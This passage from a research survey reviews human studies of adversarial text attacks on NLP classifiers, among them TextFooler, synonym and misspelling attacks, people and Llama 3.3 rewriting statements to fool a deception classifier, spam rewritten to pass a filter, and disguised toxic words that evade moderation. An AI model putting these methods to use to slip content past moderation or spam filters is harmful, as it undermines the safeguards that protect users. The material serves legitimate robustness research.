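Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, met the constraints their developers had set. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers per example from Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4, "agree", as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack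 2.70.

A rating of 3.28 is 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the similarity scores of 0.91 and 0.86 that Jin and colleagues reported. Morris and colleagues attribute much of this kind of difference to the wording of the question. Two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things. In one of their examples, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The two studies also used different judges and partly different texts, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

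The attacks also introduced grammatical errors. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick". In a separate test, workers shown a mix of original and altered film-review sentences could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

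Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with the same search method but stricter constraints. They asked people which word replacements preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum similarity between the old word and the new one. They set the minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences in the same way. TFAdjusted also used a grammar checker to reject any change that introduced an error.

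| Dataset | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted | Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | Meaning preserved (1–5), TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
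| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. People now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, although the average rating for Yelp was just under 4. Workers' accuracy at picking out the altered sentences dropped from 69.2% to 58.8%.

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that truly preserve meaning and grammar. Their evidence is good but indirect. A similarity threshold is a proxy for preserved meaning, and one strict enough to exclude most bad replacements will also exclude some good ones. TFAdjusted's success rate therefore measures how well one search does within a narrow set of permitted changes, and a person choosing the words might find valid changes outside that set.

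The word threshold caused most of the drop in success. Without it, success rose to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing only the sentence threshold brought success to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check added less than two points. TextFooler's high success rate had depended mainly on replacements that people do not regard as synonyms.

Loose constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had seemed more successful than GeneticAttack because its rules for acceptable changes were more lenient. Under the same rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with the lenient rules, 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones), but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

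### Comparing attacks on equal terms

An attack can also look better because its targets were easier. To control for this, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, adjusted six attacks until each reduced a classifier's accuracy to about the same level before comparing the texts. For restaurant and other business reviews, the levels were roughly 90%, 80% and 70%. They used four criteria: success against the classifier, similarity to the original, fluency, and whether the original label still applied. They scored the first three with software but thought people should judge the fourth.

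Three of the attacks were adapted from methods for images. They shifted the numbers that represent a word and then chose the real word nearest to the result, which often produced strings of unrelated words. Xu and colleagues first tried to measure fluency with a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it gave some of this nonsense high scores. They replaced it with a score based on the probability that another language model assigned to each sentence.

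The human evaluation included only the three best attacks: TextFooler and two white-box methods, HotFlip and TYC. Crowd workers judged 50 altered texts per attack at both the mildest and the strongest level, plus 50 originals for comparison. The workers had to pass a quiz before starting and answered hidden control questions as they worked. They judged whether the altered text was a good paraphrase, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell.

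On the short business reviews, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. HotFlip's texts scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap with the originals, but people rated them as poor paraphrases.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all three attacks lose some of the original sentiment in fooling the classifier. In effect, some of the attacks' successes came from changing the correct answer. However, for TextFooler and HotFlip, people agreed with the original sentiment more often at the strongest attack level than at the mildest, which does not fit a simple trade-off. With 50 texts per condition, chance could explain these differences.

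At the strongest level, workers even found TextFooler's texts slightly more natural than the originals, a much better result than Morris and colleagues obtained. This may be because fewer words were changed. Xu and colleagues stopped when the classifier still got about 70% of the texts right, whereas Morris and colleagues let TextFooler run until it had fooled the classifier on more than 85% of them. Texts that are harder to attack need more replacements, and each replacement can introduce an awkward word.

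Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) screened attacks on a larger scale for *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark for language models. They wanted adversarial texts with reliable labels, so they filtered the output of eight automatic attacks in two rounds. Software first removed texts that did not also mislead other models, or that changed the original too much. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed and the majority chose the original label.

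About 90% of the generated texts failed at some stage. The paper's abstract attributes all these failures to changed meanings or misled annotators, but its detailed figures show that many texts failed for a different reason. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before annotators saw them, many because they did not work on other models. Annotators disagreed about the label for 30% to 40% of the remaining texts, and the majority chose a different label from the original for another 20% to 30%. People therefore rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the texts they saw.

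Agreement among the annotators also differed by attack. On the sentiment task before screening, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was 0.20 for TextFooler's texts and 0.50 for TextBugger's. Agreement was also higher for TextBugger on the other four tasks, though the two attacks were close where agreement was very low. This supports the TextBugger paper's finding that readers cope well with misspellings.

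### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, testing nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews. They ran every attack with its default settings and obtained 25,283 successful examples. From these they drew about 3,200 texts, aiming for an even spread from small changes to as much as 40% of the words. Each participant saw nine altered texts, one from each attack. In the part of the questionnaire where people read texts without the originals, they made 1,656 judgments of altered texts, between 88 and 233 per attack.

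| Attack | Readers gave the expected label | Readers suspected alteration | Altered words found in suspected texts | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 1.70 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 53.2% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 2.09 |
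| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 2.47 |
| All attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 45.28% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | not applicable | not applicable |

Readers gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts, about 17 percentage points below the baseline for the originals, but the attacks fell into two groups. Results for FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler did not differ significantly from those for the originals, while readers did little better than chance on texts altered by BAE and CLARE.

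The way these attacks find replacements probably explains much of this. BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack use a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence. In "the acting was ___", "awful" fits as well as "superb", so the result can be fluent but mean the opposite of the original. BAE raised less suspicion than most of the attacks, yet it was among the worst at preserving meaning. The teachers who rated news headlines for Chiang and Lee had put BAE ahead of TextFooler on meaning, so the ranking of attacks may also depend on the kind of text.

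TextFooler's 85.9% is close to the figure Jin and colleagues reported for film reviews, and confirms that its texts usually keep their sentiment. But readers suspected 61.5% of those texts and, on average, rated their preservation of meaning about halfway up the scale. Someone can tell that a review is still favourable without being sure what the reviewer liked. That is enough for an attacker who only needs a positive review to remain positive, but not for one who needs to convey a particular claim.

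All nine attacks drew far more suspicion than the original texts. FGA drew the least, at 46.5%, but it and IGA had an advantage because they change at most 20% of the words. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion rose with the number of altered words, but validity did not fall measurably.

Readers seemed to suspect altered texts because their meaning was unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is not far above the rate for originals. People with a professional command of English were more suspicious of altered texts (64.6%) than native or bilingual speakers (57.0%) or people with limited English (54.8%). Their level of English made no clear difference to the labels they chose.

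Participants who saw the originals said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors, while LanguageTool, a rule-based checker, found errors in only 17.7%. Morris and colleagues had preferred automatic checks, arguing that grammar follows rules. Such a checker at least applies the same standard to every text, but readers may count an odd word choice as bad grammar.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that participants found grammatical errors more often in texts they took for human writing than in those they suspected, but this is probably because the answers were coded in reverse. The question was whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, but the analysis seems to count "yes" as reporting an error. If "yes" is instead counted as reporting no errors, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought broke the rules and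 44.6% of those they thought followed them, which makes more sense.

The same correction would remove the apparent reversal between BERTAttack and CLARE. BERTAttack would have the most grammar errors and CLARE the fewest, whether or not readers saw the originals. The figures for these two attacks would then not be evidence that seeing the original changes the ranking of attacks.

### How well readers can tell altered texts from originals

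The share of altered texts that readers suspect depends partly on how suspicious they are in general. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates this tendency from the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart. It assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of oddness, which is stronger on average for altered texts, and that the reader answers "altered" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity

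d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A hit is an altered text that the reader calls altered, and a false alarm is an original that the reader calls altered.

Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report d′, but their pooled percentages are enough to calculate it. With 60.33% hits and 21.43% false alarms,

d′ = 0.26 − (−0.79) = 1.05.

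A d′ of 0 would mean that readers could not tell altered texts from originals. At 1.05, a reader with no bias towards either answer would be right about 70% of the time when judging single texts, and about 77% when picking the altered one from a pair. The bell curves for altered and original texts still overlap a good deal, which means many altered texts seem less odd than many originals.

The data from Morris and colleagues give almost the same result. Their workers labeled 570 of 1,000 altered sentences and 186 of 1,000 original sentences as computer-altered, for a d′ of 1.07. TextFooler produced all of the altered sentences. Its texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues give a d′ of 1.08, although the participants and the selection of texts were different. Across the nine attacks, d′ ranges from 0.70 for FGA to 1.27 for PSO.

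Sensitivity can also be used to estimate how many altered texts readers would catch if they were more or less suspicious. Moderators with the same d′ of 1.05 would catch about 79% of altered texts if they could question 40% of genuine ones, but only about 28% if they could question 5%. The 60% in the survey applies to the level of suspicion participants showed after the study had told them to expect altered texts.

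These figures are approximate. Pooling answers from cautious and suspicious readers usually makes d′ lower than it is for a typical individual, and the assumption of two equally wide bell curves is untested here.

### Attacks that use language models

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues covered only English reviews of at most 50 words and attacks that replace words automatically. People may react differently to longer or more formal texts, to insertions and deletions, or to substitutions that another person wrote. The attacks date from 2018 to 2021. In a later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi notes that the study came before the surge in large language models, whose fluent text may look far less suspicious.

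The fluency of word-by-word attacks has not improved much. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate film reviews altered by five such attacks, including a new one, and only 28% to 38% of the reviews were rated fluent. These ratings come from a model rather than people, and the cut-off for "fluent" may be strict, but the new attack scored only a few percentage points higher than the best older one.

Some recent papers report no human judgments of their texts. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to choose replacements for a particular target model, and cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to about 2% or less on three sets of sentence pairs. The program changed 3% to 5% of each text on average, and the paper used a sentence encoder to measure how much of the meaning survived. One of its examples turns "people." into "peopleg", which any reader would notice. A small percentage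 of changed text is therefore a poor guide to whether readers will notice the change. The attack also has no explicit constraint on grammar.

Attacks in which a language model writes whole phrases or sentences seem to do better. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) covers attacks that alter a document so that a search engine ranks it higher. People scored original documents at 0.89 for imperceptibility, those with synonym replacements at 0.48, and those with inserted trigger phrases at 0.53. The language-model version scored higher than all the other attacks. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), people rated sentences for meaning and naturalness from 1 to 5, and gave higher ratings to those from the paper's own language-model method.

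The available ratings suggest that such texts read more naturally. But these ratings come from the attacks' developers, as TextFooler's first favorable ratings did, and the groups of judges are often still small. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), for instance, used three student annotators to rate the language of its altered texts. None of these evaluations compares many attacks with hundreds of independent readers.

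Better fluency also does not guarantee validity. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, had language models rewrite messages such as spam until a classifier let them through, while another model checked that the meaning had survived. When the researchers read the output of one version of the attack, they found that many texts were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of the content, even though the checking model had given them high similarity scores. A shortened text can be fluent but harmless, in which case the classifier may be right to pass it.

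## People attacking a classifier with live feedback

Morris and colleagues left open whether a person could find valid word replacements that a program misses. Other researchers have tested this by asking people to attack a classifier by hand.

The participant sees a text along with the target model's label and confidence, edits the text and submits it. The interface shows the new label and confidence, and the participant tries again until the label flips or the attempts run out. This is a black-box attack because the participant sees only the model's outputs. Afterwards, other people judge the edited text.

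### Replacing words by hand

The closest comparison with attack programs comes from Maximilian Mozes and colleagues in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. Their target was a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 93.8% accuracy. They recruited 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them four tasks of increasing difficulty, with four reviews in each:

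1. Write a review with a given sentiment. The model read 90% of these as intended.
2. Write a review that misleads the model. This worked 80% of the time.
3. Mislead the model by replacing words in an existing review, with no other constraints. The success rate was 86%.
4. Do the same while keeping the meaning and the grammar intact. The success rate fell to 49%.

In the last two tasks, workers could replace words but not add or delete any, the same restriction the attack programs had. The interface coloured each word by how much the model's confidence changed when a placeholder replaced it. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review. The fourth task produced 170 usable reviews, and the researchers ran four attack programs on the same reviews.

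To check the results, the researchers had 120 people on Prolific rate the sentiment of the texts from 1 to 5 and another 120 rate how natural the texts were. Each text received three or four ratings on average. The researchers counted an average sentiment rating above 3 as positive and one below 3 as negative.

By this measure, only 58% of the workers' successful texts kept their original sentiment. In the other 42%, readers had changed their minds along with the model. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attacked reviews that meet both conditions for an adversarial text:

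valid success = attack success rate × share of successful texts that keep their label.

For the workers this is 0.488 × 0.58, or about 28%.

| Attacker | Attack success | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Valid success | Average queries per successful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
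| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

The valid success rates are approximate because the researchers excluded 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3 and do not say how many came from each attacker. These neutral texts have lost their original sentiment, so they could reasonably count as failures, which would make the figures in the table upper limits.

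The length of the reviews probably made it easier to keep their sentiment, as in the TextBugger study. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but readers gave the review the lowest possible sentiment rating.

People may have done worse than the programs at preserving sentiment because the quickest way to flip a sentiment classifier is to change the sentiment, and a worker who has spent 15 rounds on a review may stop noticing how far it has drifted from the original. The pay may not have encouraged care either. The researchers offered $12.40 for what they expected to be less than an hour's work, but workers took 111 minutes on average for the fourth task alone. Academic researchers with experience in language processing had an even lower attack success rate than the crowd workers, although the paper gives no figure.

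On other measures, the workers did about as well as the programs. LanguageTool, the grammar checker, found more errors than in the original in 35% of the workers' texts, compared with 57% of TextFooler's and 92% of BAE's. Among successful texts that had kept their sentiment, naturalness fell by 0.50 points for people, 0.67 for TextFooler, and hardly at all for the other programs. None of the differences between people and programs was statistically significant, but this comparison included at most 48 human texts, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

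### What a query costs

The workers' main advantage was that they needed few queries, but their average of 10.9 covers only successful texts that kept their sentiment. Unsuccessful reviews took an average of 17.5 queries. When queries used on failures are included, people needed roughly 50 queries per valid text, compared with about 570 for TextFooler and 1,060 for BAE.

These counts also leave out the queries used to colour the words. By the paper's definition of influence, colouring a review takes about one query per word, so a 200-word review needs about 200 queries before the worker changes anything. Adding one colouring per review raises the human total to around 760 queries per valid text, more than TextFooler needs. People clearly need fewer queries than the programs only if they could have done as well without the colours, which the experiment did not test.

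The comparison also favors the programs in one way, because they can try thousands of versions and a person can't realistically do that. The researchers suggest giving the programs the same small number of attempts that people had. People are also slow. They took 111 minutes for four reviews, or nearly half an hour each, though some workers may have left the page open while doing something else.

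### Which words people chose

In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) reanalysed the same data to study how the workers had created adversarial examples. They analysed only texts that had kept their sentiment after the workers' edits.

People chose replacement words that were more common than the programs' choices. Their replacements were typically a little over half as common as the original words, while TextFooler's were about a twelfth as common. A detector that looks for unexpectedly rare words would therefore have less evidence of human edits.

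People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals, measured by the distance between word embeddings. Only the Genetic attack matched them, probably because it chooses replacements using the same kind of embeddings. The measure covers about three-quarters of the human replacements, since the rest included words without an embedding.

Mozes and colleagues also conclude that people target sentiment words more than programs do, although only the difference from BAE was significant. Sentiment words made up 23% of the words people replaced and 17% to 22% of those the programs replaced. The difference was larger among the substitutes, where sentiment words made up 21% of those people chose and 4% to 14% of those chosen by three of the programs, though SememePSO matched people. People tend to replace one opinion word with another, while programs often substitute a neutral word.

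Colouring the words seems to have had little effect on the order in which people replaced them. The correlation between a word's influence and how early someone replaced it was −0.05. Attacks succeeded somewhat more often when people had replaced more influential words, with a correlation of 0.26. This is weak evidence that workers could have managed without the colouring, but the researchers cannot tell who used it.

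Most of the fall in the model's confidence came in the first six rounds of changes. Further rounds added little on average, which suggests that people soon run out of good ideas for a given review. The data come from one set of film reviews, and nobody recorded how well the workers knew English.

### People against a language model

The programs in these comparisons choose words by fixed rules, but a large language model can read the feedback and rewrite the whole text, as a person can. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, directly compared people with large language models in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and analysis.

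The target was a classifier that labels short autobiographical statements as truthful or deceptive. The truthful ones came from people recalling real events, and the deceptive ones from people who had read a summary of someone else's event and invented a story to match. The classifier was right 78% of the time.

In this task, readers cannot check the label by reading the statement, because its truth depends on what happened and people detect lies barely better than chance. An attack must therefore preserve the account of what happened, instead of people's judgment of the label.

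Each of 330 people rewrote one statement, and Llama 3.3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, made 330 attacks under the same instructions. Both had up to ten attempts per attack, saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt, and had to stay within 20 words of the original length. The researchers used only statements that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, because otherwise some attackers would have started with a text that needed only a slight change to alter the label.

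The researchers excluded 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 Llama attacks containing a version that was too short. A separate group of 349 people then judged whether each attacker's best version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. On a scale from 1 to 5, the originals averaged 3.56, Llama's versions 3.66 and the human versions 3.15. To make the groups comparable, they removed the lowest-rated human texts one by one until there was no longer strong evidence that the human texts differed from the originals. This removed 70 of the 293 human texts and none of Llama's.

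| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, truth made to look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, lie made to look like the truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Attempts to reach the largest effect, truth to lie | 4.70 | 3.87 |
| Attempts to reach the largest effect, lie to truth | 4.21 | 2.39 |

People did equally well in both directions. Llama was excellent at making lies look true and almost incapable of the reverse.

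The human rates exclude the 70 removed texts. If all 70 count as failures, people succeeded in 117 of 293 cases, or 40%, against 54% for Llama over both directions. This comparison is probably slightly unfair to people, because some of the removed texts may have been acceptable and Llama's lowest-rated texts stayed in. Still, in both experiments, people preserved the original less well than the automated methods did. The tables in the 2021 paper show 58% for people and 82% to 93% for the programs, although the introduction to the 2026 paper says that human changes stayed valid more often in that earlier study.

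People took 46% more attempts than Llama to reach their largest effect, although Pfründer and colleagues had predicted that people would need fewer. The gap was clear only when the task was to make lies look true. Among attacks that flipped the label, people and Llama did not differ reliably in the number of attempts to the first flip. People's efficiency compared with older programs may therefore have come from their command of the language, which a language model also has.

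The paper reports that human attacks damaged the classifier more than Llama's did, which is true by the measure it uses, AUC, but not by accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random truthful statement as more truthful than a random deceptive one. It was 0.86 on the full test set, 0.59 after human attacks and 0.77 after Llama's. Accuracy was 48% after human attacks and 46% after Llama's. Llama's rewriting made nearly everything look truthful, so the classifier mislabelled most of the deceptive statements, but the truthful ones still tended to score higher.

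### Why the language model failed in one direction

To test whether paraphrasing alone made lies look more truthful to this classifier, the researchers also had Llama rewrite the statements under instructions that didn't mention deception. A single plain rewrite made 35.4% of the lies pass as true, compared with 53.8% for the first attempt under the adversarial instructions. Rewriting alone could therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the first-attempt success. Neither set of instructions worked on even 1% of truthful statements.

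Differences in how the texts were changed may explain this result. When people tried to make a true account look false, their rewrites contained more words about thinking and had a lower combined score for sensory, contextual and emotional detail. When they tried to make a lie look true, they did the reverse. Both patterns fit psychological theories of how invented accounts differ from remembered ones. Llama made the changes associated with truth whether its goal was to make a text look true or false.

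The researchers think people have an accurate sense of how lies read, even if they cannot describe it. That is plausible, but participants had up to ten rounds of feedback from one classifier, and some may have learned what that classifier responded to. Testing the same rewrites on other classifiers or on human judges would help distinguish these explanations.

Llama's failure may not extend to other language models. The researchers chose it from three open models because it was the most effective overall, but on truthful statements Qwen 3, another of the three, moved the classifier's confidence by an average of 17 points, compared with Llama's 10. All three worked from a single set of instructions with no examples, and stronger models now exist.

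Human rewrites were also harder to tell from the originals. Simple classifiers trained on 30 measures of language distinguished Llama's rewrites from the originals with 99% to 100% accuracy, but human rewrites with only 70% to 77%. The test sets were small, at 114 and 90 texts. People had changed the statements less, so a detector that looks for signs of tampering would probably have more trouble with their rewrites.

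### Writing new texts against a model

Starting from an existing text limits what a person can do. A person writing freely has no original to preserve, but must write something that people can answer correctly and the model cannot.

In *Trick Me If You Can*, people wrote questions for Quizbowl, a quiz in which each question is a paragraph that starts with hard clues and gets easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The interface showed the writers a question-answering system's top five guesses, the point in the question where the system first got the answer right, and the words that had influenced it.

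One author, writing about Johannes Brahms, began with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The system identified the composer at once, because Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The author replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job, and the system guessed Chopin. The title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" then let the system identify Brahms again, so the author translated it into German.

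In all, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions. To check that these were fair, the researchers read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions. Players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial questions earlier. One neural system that the question writers had never seen answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 32.4% of the questions written to fool a different system, which worked like a search engine.

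Questions written against the search-based system also misled the neural ones, but questions written against a neural system left the search-based one largely unaffected. The writers' methods may explain the difference. They beat the search-based system by removing the names and phrases that gave an answer away, which deprives any system of evidence, whereas adding a confusing clue was often enough to beat the neural system.

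In a sample of 100 questions, 38% relied on paraphrase, 26% on clues that were new to the systems, and 25% on several steps of reasoning. One question of the last kind, which no synonym search would produce, asks for the man honoured by the building where Martin Luther King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech. People can work out that the answer is Abraham Lincoln.

These writers were enthusiasts who knew the format and competed for prizes. Ordinary crowd workers make more mistakes, so their successes need checking. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), workers read a passage and wrote a sentence that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. If the model chose a different label from the writer's, other workers labelled the sentence without help from the model.

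The model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of all sentences, but other people confirmed the writer's label for only about half of these, or 9.52% of the total. In the rest, the writer may have been wrong instead of the model. As with the film reviews, counting every disagreement as a success would have nearly doubled the success rate.

Nie and colleagues repeated the procedure for three rounds, each time against a stronger model. The confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.6% in the third, and writers' average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The third round also used more varied passages, so the model's improvement may not explain the whole change.

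### What the live model changes

People can write difficult texts without seeing a model's answers, so a high success rate does not show that the feedback helped. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) addressed this by randomly assigning workers to one of two models or to a control group with no model. All workers wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage they saw. Those assigned a model saw its answers and earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

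The study aimed to find out which questions make better training data, but the results also give a rough idea of what feedback adds to an attack. The BERT model that workers were trying to fool gave exactly the right answer to 29.6% of a random sample of their questions, compared with 32.5% of the control group's questions about the same passages. Together, the bonus and the feedback lowered the model's accuracy by only about three percentage points.

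Even that may be too high, since the researchers kept only passages on which at least one worker had fooled the model. The published table also gives identical figures for two models, so one set may be a copying error. But a third model, RoBERTa, shows a similar gap of about four points. Much of the difficulty apparently came from how crowd workers write questions in general, which differed from the models' training data.

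Feedback changed what people wrote about. Workers who saw BERT's answers asked more questions beginning with "what" and fewer about dates and people, probably because they noticed that the model handled those well. Kaushik and colleagues warn that this skews the data towards questions that quickly fool one model. They suggest having workers edit an existing question instead of writing a new one.

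The skew affected the models trained on the adversarial questions. They usually did better on other adversarial test sets, with gains of 6 to 9 points for RoBERTa, but mostly did worse on 12 datasets from other sources. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of the 12 when trained on the control group's questions instead. Training only on the questions that had fooled the model gave worse results than training on a random sample from the same workers.

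In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that such studies stop too soon. Over 20 rounds, separate groups of workers wrote sentences about ten passages, working with no model, a fixed model, or a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked every label.

For the first four rounds, sentences written without a model gave the best training results. By the end, the model trained on sentences written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on sentences written without a model, on a test that experts had written without trying to fool any model. Workers found the updated model harder to fool as the rounds went on, while their success against the fixed model stayed roughly level. Updating the model seems to push people to try new kinds of difficulty once the old ones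 stop working. Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages, though, so they could not show that this holds for language tasks in general.

### How long a human-written attack lasts

Texts that defeat today's model may be easy for next year's. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measured this with a score that compares people and models on the same questions. It uses item response theory, which test designers use to estimate how hard an exam question is and how able each candidate is. For a participant with skill β and a question with difficulty θ, the probability of a correct answer is

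p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))),

where γ measures how sharply the question separates strong participants from weak ones. The basic score for a question is the gap between this probability for a typical skilled person and for a typical skilled model. Dividing the gap by 1 + δ, where δ measures how much the results of expert people vary, penalises questions that may be ambiguous. A further factor rewards questions that separate participants well.

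In an invented example, a question has θ = 0 and γ = 1, the skilled person has β = 1, and the skilled model has β = −0.5. Their probabilities are 73% and 38%, a gap of 0.35. If δ is 0.25, the gap shrinks to 0.28 before the final factor is applied. A negative score would mean the question is easier for models than for people.

When Sung and colleagues scored four collections using models available in 2020, the questions from *Trick Me If You Can* scored highest. By 2024, their score had fallen sharply to 0.13, two other collections had dropped below zero, and the researchers' own new set scored 0.31. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so even the positive scores may no longer hold.

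### What people add to a search

A person can draw on anything they know about the subject, the language and the likely reader, while a word-replacement program can only choose from the candidates its designers allow. This freedom led to the German title in the Brahms question and let participants in the deception experiment adapt their approach to the goal. It helps less when people may only replace single words, and they were weakest at this in the 2021 experiment. Its researchers suggest letting people rephrase whole passages instead.

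People preserve a text's meaning less reliably while they focus on the model's score. Some tools now suggest edits for the person to accept or reject.

It remains unclear how much of the human advantage will last, because none of these experiments gave a current language model and skilled, well-paid people the same texts, number of queries and check on meaning. The experiments also didn't ask people to get an abusive message past a moderation filter, where they could have tried edits that would be too obvious in a film review.

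## Combining human judgement with automatic search

A program can try far more versions of a text than a person can, but it cannot reliably detect which of them keep the original meaning. Several methods therefore use a program to search and people to judge. Some take their edits from human writing. In others, a person chooses among the program's suggestions or screens its finished texts. Still others collect human ratings in advance and turn them into a rule or score that the program applies automatically.

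### Misspellings that people have already written

Most character-level attacks are based on researchers' guesses about how people disguise words, such as swapping two neighbouring letters. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead used a program called ANTHRO to collect real disguises from about 18 million texts. The texts came from nine collections, including social media posts, news comments and search queries, which they chose because abusive writers often disguise their words. The human judgement at this stage comes from the original writers rather than from raters, since the writers chose each spelling and expected readers to understand it.

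The program groups words by sound. It builds on Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter and turns most of the remaining consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" share a code. The program's version also recognises characters that look alike. Unrelated words can still share a code, so the program also limits how many letters may differ. The resulting dictionary contains more than 600,000 variants, such as "republikan" for "republican". To attack a text, the program ranks the words by importance, much as TextFooler does, and tries the recorded variants of each.

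Le and colleagues searched 34 million news comments for the variants of offensive words that different attacks produce, to see how many occur in real use. They found 56% of ANTHRO's variants but only 7% of TextBugger's, although TextBugger is meant to imitate human typing errors. For two attacks that use accents and look-alike characters, the figure was below 0.3%.

The paper's user studies compared ANTHRO with TextBugger on toxic comments where both had fooled a BERT classifier. Participants saw the original comment and both altered versions. In one task they chose the version that better preserved the meaning, and in another the one a person was more likely to have written. They could also say they could not decide. Crowd workers favoured ANTHRO 82% of the time on meaning and 71% on human likeness. Professional annotators with experience of abusive text favoured it 75% and 70% of the time.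 Each percentage is based on about 50 observations. The paper's headline gains, over 50% for meaning and 40% for human likeness, are relative to an even split, so a 70% share counts as a 40% gain.

These results rank two attacks, but because the comparison included no unaltered texts, they cannot show whether readers would take ANTHRO's output for ordinary writing. Some participants explained that they recognised a misspelling from Reddit or YouTube, or had searched Reddit to see whether people used it. Readers who do not spend time on such sites might find the same spelling odd.

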